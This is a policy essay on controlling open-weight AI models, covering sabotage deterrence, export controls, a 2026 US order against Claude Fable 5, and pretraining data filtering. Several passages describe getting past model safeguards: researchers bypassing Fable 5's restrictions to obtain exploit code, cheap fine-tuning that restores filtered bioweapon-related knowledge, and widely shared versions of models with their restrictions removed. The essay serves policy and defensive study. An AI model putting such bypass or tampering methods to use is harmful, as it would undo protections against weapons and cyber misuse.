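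Material accounting, which can detect five missing kilograms of uranium, would not detect the theft of a model file. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checked the developer's servers afterwards would find nothing missing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rival AI projects, roughly as Stuxnet sabotaged Natanz. They consider a state that tries to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. Its rivals might be at its mercy if it succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if the developers lost control of the system. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished.

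Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side knew that a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. A state worried about a rival's project would begin with espionage. It could then secretly degrade the training run, for example through insiders or hackers, and later launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply. Bombing would come next, although they think it would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. If every major power expects such a response, the threat should deter them all from rushing to build superintelligence.

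The argument assumes that data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. An underground data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Iran, by contrast, could put a useful amount of enriched uranium in a tunnel.

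Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the proposal in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). They doubt that the standoff would be as stable as the nuclear one, partly because it lacks an equally clear red line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual enough that two governments could honestly disagree about whether a training run had become dangerous. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the nuclear comparison that year. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. To sabotage an AI project, it would have to strike first, before the project had harmed anyone, and the target might treat that as the start of a war.

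Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. They want states to say in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They see the standoff as temporary and as giving states a reason to negotiate better verification.

Iran's record supports the critics on two points. American and Israeli estimates of how far the same bombing had set the programme back differed by years, so a government that sabotaged a training run might not know whether it had worked. The attacks also led to inspectors losing their access, and the sabotage proposal needs such access so that states can tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. But the record also shows that governments will use sabotage and force even when they expect only a delay, so the threat is credible.

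Destroying a data centre might delay a training run only briefly, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model. If a recent copy survives elsewhere, they lose perhaps a day of training plus the time it takes to find new chips. Hidden sabotage can cause a longer delay because, as with Stuxnet, the damage grows until the victim notices it. If someone corrupts a run on day 20 and the developers discover it on day 80, they may have to go back to the copy from day 20 and repeat 60 days of work.

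### After the weights are public

A rival can threaten a training run because it has a location, an owner and a finishing date, none of which a released model has. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and call published weights that can help with weapons of mass destruction "irreversibly proliferated". They think public release could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

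Simple probability works against anyone who tries to destroy the copies. A smuggler who sends many shipments is likely to lose at least one, but a government trying to erase a model has to find every copy. If it finds and deletes each one independently with probability p, its chance of removing all n copies is:

pⁿ

If an effort to eliminate every copy of a model had a 99 per cent chance of success with each one, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of eliminating all 100 copies and a 0.004 per cent chance of eliminating all 1,000. A single remaining copy could replace all the others within hours.

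Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on prevention. They want an international ban on publishing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the ability of an expert virologist. Open models may already have passed that threshold on written tests, since the fine-tuned gpt-oss came close to o3 in biology and o3 had outscored most expert virologists. Such scores can overstate what users achieve in a laboratory, so a ban would need a threshold closer to real harm. Governments would also have to agree on that threshold before the next developer published its weights.

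After a model is released, a government can still act against the people who use it and the hardware it runs on. It can seize a criminal group's servers or pressure a hosting company to close an account. Each measure affects one user at a time, and neither helps much against a small model on a laptop. Bombing Moonshot's data centres would delay the company's next model, but copies of Kimi K3 elsewhere would keep running.

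## Export controls and the exception for what is already public

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods or knowledge abroad. Governments have used them to limit the spread of nuclear technology since the 1950s, and the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Most of these laws contain a public-domain exception, so nobody needs a licence for information that is already available to anyone. The exception allows a library to lend books on uranium enrichment, and it usually covers the weights of a published AI model too.

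### The nuclear suppliers' rule

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an association of governments that follow common rules for nuclear exports. Forty-eight governments, including the United States, Russia and China, backed the version of the rules that the IAEA circulated as *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016). Each government applies the rules through its own law. A "trigger list" names reactors, reprocessing plants, enrichment equipment and other items that suppliers should export only under IAEA safeguards and with the recipient's promise not to use them for a bomb. Suppliers should control the technology for each item, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use it, as strictly as the item itself.

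Under a separate clause, these controls "do not apply to information 'in the public domain'" or to basic scientific research. Information is in the public domain if somebody has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", even if it is copyrighted. A published textbook on centrifuges therefore needs no licence, but a manual that a manufacturer gives only to customers who agree to keep it secret does. The same test applies to software.

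The exception is narrower than it seems. It covers published drawings of a centrifuge, but the centrifuge itself stays on the trigger list. Most practical help also remains controlled, because the guidelines count training, skills and working knowledge as technology, and tacit knowledge cannot be put in the public domain through publication.

The guidelines are especially strict about enrichment plants. For proven methods, suppliers should avoid sharing design and manufacturing knowledge, and should deliver plants only under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication". The buyer can run the plant but not copy it. Similarly, customers can use a hosted AI model without holding its weights. Publishing the weights lets every user run the model and copy it.

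Language models are not on the trigger list, so none of this applies to them directly. But American and Chinese officials have written similar exceptions into their own AI rules, where the exempt information is the finished model itself.

### The American rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm Faegre Drinker gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models of 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or two-fifths of the threshold.

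A company needed a licence to send such weights to almost any country, but there was an easier route for recipients based in the United States and 18 partners such as Japan and Britain. The rule put no new restriction on foreigners who used a model through its provider's servers. It also required no licence for open weights, and BIS described this exclusion as consistent with its general practice.

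BIS justified the control by arguing that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The same is true of published weights as soon as they are released. Under the rule, a company needed permission to give its most advanced weights to one Brazilian customer, but it could have posted the same file on a public website without permission.

The rule made more sense as a measure against theft, which is how BIS mostly presented it. The companies at the frontier had commercial reasons to keep their weights private, so few were likely to publish them to escape the controls. There were also political reasons for the exemption. An article in Just Security links it to the backlash against California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of very large models. Critics said the bill would end open releases, and the governor vetoed it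 in September 2024.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the administration complained that the rule had "stifled American innovation". The withdrawal included the control-list entry for weights, so officials had to find another legal basis when they wanted to restrict an AI model a year later.

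### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and has strong restrictions, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Lawfare calls the order the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

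The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them, including Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is correct, though, the government shut down a hosted model over something that could already be done with an open model, which no order could have withdrawn.

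The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to specific customers in China, but never this broadly. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered every foreigner.

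The main legal difficulty was whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review notes that BIS had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that export law assumes an item crosses a border, but a hosted model's weights stay in the country when someone abroad uses it.

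The department could reply that access leads to possession, because a competitor can distil the model from its answers. Existing law gives this argument little support. The rules on release to foreigners don't cover the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the readable source code from it. The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the exception for widely distributed software. That would have been harder, since Anthropic had never released Fable 5's weights, and the exception fits Kimi K2.7 far better.

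One customer sued on 23 June. Three days later the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and promised officials early access to its most capable future models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown. Customers had Fable 5 back the next day. The lawsuit was only a week old when the controls were lifted, so the episode probably settled no legal questions.

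The shutdown succeeded as a test of control, because one letter to one company removed a model from the whole world. But it also helped promote open-weight models. Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 on 13 June and marketed it as a model that no border could cut off. Z.ai must have been preparing the release for some time, but the order gave the company its best argument for the model. Governments that already saw open weights as insurance against losing a supplier now had an example of such a loss.

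### China's draft of October 2026

Chinese leaders have promised both openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and cooperation, then for stronger risk awareness and controllable AI. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warned against reading the speech as a decision for open releases, because Beijing had not yet worked out how to balance the two.

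On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a partial answer, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the two levels:

- The draft prohibits exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems.
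- It restricts other items, including designs for advanced AI chips and some AI information-processing technology. Exporters of these would need a licence.

A Chinese industry researcher told the newspaper that "core" large models fall in the prohibited group and "important" ones in the restricted group. DIGITIMES' *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that a model's ranking matters too. Everything else would stay free to export. These tiers resemble those the law professor Chen Bing had proposed.

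The Chinese draft covers models that a company installs on computers abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order of June did the opposite, restricting access to a model whose weights stayed in the United States. The Chinese line is better suited to preventing latent capability, because a provider keeps control of its own servers but not of a copy installed abroad.

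Open models get two concessions. Exports of open-source technology would go through simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers would need no licence. These provisions are consistent only if publishing a restricted model for the first time counts as an export. Otherwise a developer could publish the model without a licence and then claim the exemption because it was public. The final text will need to settle whether first publication counts. Even if it does, any punishment for a developer who broke the rule would not stop others from using the file.

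The ministries took comments until 15 November, so the catalogue was still a proposal when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. But from 16 October, exporters already had to register certain technology transfers while they waited for the final rules.

| Rule | Unpublished weights or technology | Online access | Already public | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | Controlled if linked to a listed nuclear item | Not mentioned | Exempt | In use through national laws |
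| US rule, January 2025 | Licence for the most advanced closed weights | No new limits | Exempt | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US order, June 2026 | Licence for two named models | Licence for every foreign national | Not mentioned | Lifted after 18 days |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Some prohibited, some licensed | Excluded | Exempt | Open for comment until 15 November |

### Why the law leaves public material alone

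The simplest reason for the exception is that controlling public information rarely achieves anything. A government can punish its own citizens for mailing a textbook to a foreign colleague, but the colleague can still buy the book. Law-abiding teachers, librarians and exporters would bear the burden of checking every document they sent. Scientists also need to discuss their results freely, which is why the nuclear guidelines exempt basic research along with public information.

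The First Amendment is another reason for the exception in the United States. It protects publishing and reading, and courts are most suspicious of orders that stop a publication in advance. The export rules and the separate law on economic sanctions both contain exceptions that reflect this.

The hardest test of these principles came in 1979, when The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. In March, a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication because he thought the risk of nuclear war if he wrongly allowed the article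 outweighed the temporary loss of the magazine's freedom if he wrongly blocked it.

The government argued that individually harmless facts could become dangerous when one author combined them. A similar argument applies to AI models, which may be more useful to an attacker than the public papers that developers trained them on.

A researcher then found reports containing similar secrets on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where they had been since officials declassified them by mistake. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day. The magazine ran the article in November, and no higher court decided whether the ban had been lawful.

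The injunction held for about six months and failed as soon as one other person published. Nobody has shown that the article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb. A country would still have needed an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, along with the plants, materials and engineers to make one. In the formula for time to capability, publication removed the time needed to work out the idea, a small part of the total.

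Courts have since had to decide how far software counts as speech. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption programs, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. In 1999 an appeal panel ruled that source code was speech and the licensing scheme unlawful. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did.

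Model weights are a harder case than source code because people cannot read them, which makes them closer to the machine-readable version of a program. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can check and extend their work, which is the purpose of scientific communication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. When licensing schemes cover other kinds of speech, American courts have usually required clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. The order of June 2026 was a confidential letter that took effect at once, so it would have been a poor model for such a scheme.

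The reasons for the exception apply fairly well to AI, but its consequences differ. Nuclear law exempts public information but still controls equipment and material, which are the hard part of building a weapon. A published model is itself the equipment, so for a harm that needs only a computer, the exception leaves export law almost nothing else to control.

### What governments can still control

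Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place in the supply chain that many users must go through and only a few companies run. Five possible chokepoints are first publication, chips, cloud services, hosting sites and commercial use.

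**First publication** offers the most control, because only a few companies can train a leading model and each has to decide to release it. A licence at this point would work like the injunction against The Progressive, and would have the same weakness. Suppose k developers outside the licensing scheme could each publish a comparable model, at random times that average m months from now. The expected wait until the first of them does so is:

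m / k

With four such developers and an average of 12 months, the public gets the model after about three months. If a government binds one of the four, the wait rises only to four months. Binding three raises it to 12. These figures are invented, but in this model the last developers to join a scheme add far more delay than the first. A purely American scheme would leave out the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models.

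Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, so controls on them have lasted. BIS restricted sales to China in 2022, widened the controls in 2023 and added advanced memory in December 2024. The controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, and the resulting chip shortage is one reason those developers publish their weights. An article in Just Security argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

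Chip controls restrict the use of a published model much less than they restrict training. The rule of January 2025 focused on the large clusters needed for training and let small orders through once the seller notified BIS. The 16 chips that can run Kimi K3 would almost certainly have counted as a small order. A rule strict enough to restrict an order of 16 chips would also restrict orders from universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

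Cloud services long offered a way around the chip controls. BIS said in a series of opinions from 2009 to 2014 that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers make with it (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). A Chinese firm that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country. In November 2026 the department issued a regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*).

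That regulation targets a country, but a criminal group can rent chips through a front company somewhere else. Catching such a group would require identity checks on customers everywhere and some monitoring of what they run. These measures are worth taking for the largest open models, which most people cannot run at home, but they will become less useful as smaller models that run on personal computers catch up.

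**Hosting sites** such as Hugging Face could refuse to carry a dangerous model or ask for identification before a download. This would stop casual users and make the model harder to find. Determined users could still share the file directly, despite its size. Kimi K3 takes up 1,560 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection would transfer in about 35 hours. Sites could act much more effectively in the first few hours after a release, before many people had finished downloading.

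Commercial use is the easiest to regulate, since companies have offices, bank accounts and lawyers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims and focusing on firms that provide access to models, which it says are often best placed to act. Rules for these firms would reach a large share of the people who use big open models, but not a ransomware gang running a model on a server it controls, so they work best alongside cloud controls that make such servers harder to rent anonymously.

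### The American debate about a ban

In July 2026 both governments signalled that they might restrict open models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which makes it illegal to supply them with controlled American goods without a licence. The stated aim was to protect investment in American models. Some officials accused Chinese developers of distilling those models without permission and talked of restricting Chinese open models in return.

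The Entity List would be a clumsy tool for reducing misuse. It governs what Americans may send to a listed company, so it could make it harder for the company to train its next model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading models it has already released. Export law in general is a poor fit because it controls what leaves the United States, and these models come in from abroad. An existing executive order on foreign information technology deals with imports and might fit better, but Congress has barred the president from using the underlying emergency powers against "informational materials", which might include published weights.

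Technology companies responded with a public campaign against a ban. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models, foreign or domestic, is a terrible idea, but says the campaign "overshot its mark" by implying that open models should be exempt from risk rules. It argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This is a reasonable middle position, but it does not resolve the hardest case. Anyone can remove an open model's restrictions, so withholding the weights may be the only effective way to reduce the risk of some models.

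Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called open models "inherently decelerationist" because developers have less reason to invest in a frontier model if others give away something similar. On this view, a world of open weights would end with governments supplying AI as a public service. Truth on the Market replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and favors a mix of open and proprietary models, partly so that defensive tools spread widely. Ball's argument is mainly about investment, so even if it is right, it gives no reason to think a particular open model is dangerous. A rule based on it would restrict harmless models along with harmful ones.

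The practical objections to a ban are stronger. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers et al., 2026) considers what a ban would look like, whether anyone could carry it out and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. The answers depend heavily on exactly what the government bans.

A ban on possessing or using existing models would be close to unenforceable. They have already been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times, and police would have to search private computers to find the copies. Defenders would lose the tools first, because companies would obey the ban and criminals mostly would not. The critics in Just Security who expect limits on public information to be "porous and ineffective" are right about such a ban.

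The US government could enforce a ban on new American releases because it knows who the developers are. But users would probably switch to Chinese models, and the United States would lose influence over the systems that other countries build on. Public access to the capability would hardly change as long as Chinese companies kept publishing models at least as strong as the American ones.

Requiring a licence for first publication above a capability threshold avoids several of these problems. It would not affect old or weak models, and developers would know in advance what they had to prove. The objection that controls on public information leak does not apply, because the weights are not public yet. The licence still needs a good threshold, however. Counting training operations, as the January 2025 rule did, is simple but misses small models trained using larger ones. Testing for dangerous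 abilities is more relevant but cannot prove a model safe. If courts treat weights as speech, the government would also have to defend each refusal promptly before a judge.

The United States may already have part of such a system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework for AI models as licensing in practice. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An unpublished standard is a particular problem for open releases, because a developer who misjudges whether it covers a model cannot later withdraw that model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

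China's draft could become the other half if the final version requires developers to get a licence before publishing a restricted model. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, where they could discuss a common threshold. An agreement would be more effective than either country's rule alone, for the same reason that binding three developers out of four delays a release much longer than binding one. To reach it, they would have to separate dangerous capabilities from their disputes over chips and distillation, but so far both governments have used the same export laws for all three.

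## Removing the dangerous part before release: denatured nuclear fuel and the Deep Ignorance models

Governments would find it easier to license the publication of a model if its developer had first removed the knowledge that makes it dangerous. In 1946, American planners hoped to make bomb material unsuitable for weapons so that any country could use it for power and research. The idea soon proved less promising than it had sounded, but a later programme to change the fuel in research reactors has worked fairly well. Some AI developers are now trying something similar by filtering dangerous subjects out of their training text.

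### Spoiling uranium for bombs

The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed putting an international authority in charge of dangerous nuclear work because it held that inspectors could never reliably stop a government from diverting material from its own plants. Individual countries would keep the safe work, and "denaturing" uranium-235 and plutonium would have made more of the useful work safe. Time magazine called the claim that they could be denatured the "heart & soul" of the report.

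The word "denatured" comes from the alcohol trade, where producers add chemicals to industrial alcohol so that people won't drink it. To denature bomb material, a supplier would mix in another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element react almost identically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them.

Twelve days after the report came out, the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project veterans, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped to write the report. They said a country could recover the bomb material with a smaller version of the wartime separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Building the plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had a plant would need only months. Some denatured material would still work in a bomb, with much less effect. The scientists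 expected denaturing to help but said it could not "of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare".

### Changing the fuel in research reactors

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. Many of them ran on highly enriched uranium, which a thief or a government could have used in a bomb. In 1978 the United States began helping operators switch to fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent. This fuel is denatured in the 1946 sense, because uranium-238 dilutes the uranium-235. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), the IAEA considers such fuel unusable in a bomb "without transmutation or further enrichment".

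By the mid-2010s, operators had converted or closed 88 of the 200 reactors that the US government had identified, according to the National Academies. The US Department of Energy counts a reactor at Kyoto University, converted in 2024, as the 111th. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) reports that 33 countries and Taiwan had given up all their highly enriched uranium, and that the effort had removed nearly seven tons of it from civilian sites. That would be enough for more than 200 bombs if all of it was weapons-grade.

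Progress has been slow, and part of it came from closing reactors rather than converting them. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* gives an earlier count of 71 reactors converted, 28 shut down and 72 still using highly enriched fuel, often because scientists did not want to lose performance. *Reactor conversions need time not more money*, in Physics Today, reports that the United States did not expect to convert the last of its six remaining reactors until 2032. NS Energy reported that Russia had more than 40 per cent of the world's remaining reactors using this fuel in 2016 and did not treat conversion as a priority.

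The programme could still remove fuel that suppliers had delivered decades before, whereas filtering training data can only make future models safer. Venezuela shut down its research reactor in the early 1990s, and a team from the United States, Venezuela and the IAEA removed the last 13.5 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium in 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026).

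The protection that low-enriched fuel gives depends on who has it. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Removing 965 of the other atoms leaves 35, which makes the uranium-235 share 20 per cent. Removing another 27 leaves 8, and the share is close to 90 per cent. Fuel just below the 20 per cent limit has therefore been through about nine-tenths of the enrichment work. A country with a centrifuge plant, such as Iran before the 2025 strikes, could finish enriching it quickly. A terrorist group that stole the fuel would have to build a plant first, which is probably beyond any such group.

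### Training a model without the dangerous text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could build a similar barrier into an open-weight model. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological weapons.

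The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed those with fewer than two such terms, which was more than 90 per cent of them. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then read the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a Deep Ignorance model.

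O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They did not test whether anyone could make a weapon with the models' help. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

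The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of biology text they had removed. Protections that developers add after the main training had usually failed within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. O'Brien and colleagues found no larger attack of this kind in the literature.

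Filtering gave much less protection when the models were supplied with the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract that contained each answer. An extra protection that disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects made it harder for models to use the abstracts, but no model withstood hostile training combined with supplied passages.

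O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This is a good reply when the user needs a single fact, but a weaker one for the AI agents of late 2026, which can search many papers and combine what they find. Most of what a filter removes from a training set is still on the internet, so a user with a good search tool can give much of it back to the model.

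The closest AI equivalent of denaturing would be to add something that spoils the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried this, by having another model rewrite biology papers with errors in them and mixing the results into the training data. Adding these papers did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

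### The cost of putting it back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more for little extra money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter costs under $100. By their estimate, one training run takes about ten hours on a single advanced chip, which rents for about $5 an hour. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text.

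Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences rather than language. They removed all viral proteins from the training data. The largest model became much worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored its ability.

Two other teams used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data, whereas earlier filters had removed whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth as much computation. Filtering whole documents had a far smaller effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth as much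 computation. When asked medical questions, the word-filtered models often wrote nonsense, for example that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered documents and also adjusted the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. The table compares what it took to restore the lost ability in three of these studies.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Parameters in the largest model | What it took to restore |
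| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens, or under $100 of computing |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, both measures | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens |

The second measure made the filter about 20 times harder to undo, raising the amount of text needed from 100,000 tokens, roughly one book, to 2.1 million, roughly twenty books. That is still a small amount. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to test questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a smaller model predicted the text of medical papers, so the much larger figure for Deep Ignorance does not mean that its filter was 3,000 times stronger than Glarou and Jaggi's.

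Without a standard test, developers can easily overrate a protection. *TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 open-weight models, notes that developers often report that their protections resist thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers have found that the best last for only several hundred. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any protection, so a developer can only hope to make undoing it sufficiently burdensome.

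Restoring the removed capability may cost more in larger models. When Maiwald and colleagues went from a model with 650 million parameters to one with 3 billion, the cost rose three- to sixfold, roughly in proportion to size. If cost kept rising at that rate, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. This is a long extrapolation from protein models, but a criminal group could afford it even if the true cost were several times higher.

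Computing is only part of the bill. The cost of restoring a model, R, is the cost of the data, D, plus the cost of the computing, C:

R = D + C

D, the cost of the data, may be much larger than C. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues think good training data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If D is $50,000 and C is $100, the data accounts for almost the whole cost. For viral proteins, D is close to zero because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned little about one family of viruses from data on others, which suggests that restricting access to data on the most dangerous viruses could help. Such a restriction would be the closest equivalent in AI to denying someone with denatured fuel the enrichment plant needed to make it usable in a weapon.

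However, somebody has to pay R only once, because anyone who restores a model can publish the result. If n people use it, the cost per user is R/n. At $50,100 and 1,000 users, that is about $50 each. People already share altered models this way. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that the website Hugging Face carries thousands of versions of open models without their original restrictions. Enriched uranium cannot spread like this, because every kilogram of low-enriched fuel has to go through a plant.

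### Can a filter remove hacking skills?

A filter needs a subject with fairly clear boundaries. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for whole fields of science and less well for narrow topics or general behaviour such as rudeness. It can fail even in biology. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues class that filter as ineffective and suspect that success depends on the details.

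They consider cyber skills an open question because attack and defence are so closely connected. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs writing malicious software with writing security tools, and hiding from detection with spotting intruders. A programmer who looks for a flaw to fix it does much the same work as one who wants to exploit it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for deliberately developing offensive skills in AI and controlling who can use them, an approach that works only for hosted models.

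There is some evidence that hacking and programming skills can be partly separated. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that extra training in programming sometimes made models better at hacking puzzles and sometimes made them considerably worse, so learning to attack seems to require some examples of attacks. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became very good at attacks after training aimed at programming. And when Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model's score on the company's attack test fell by only about a tenth. A filter can probably reduce a model's hacking ability, but removing most of that ability might also ruin the model for programmers.

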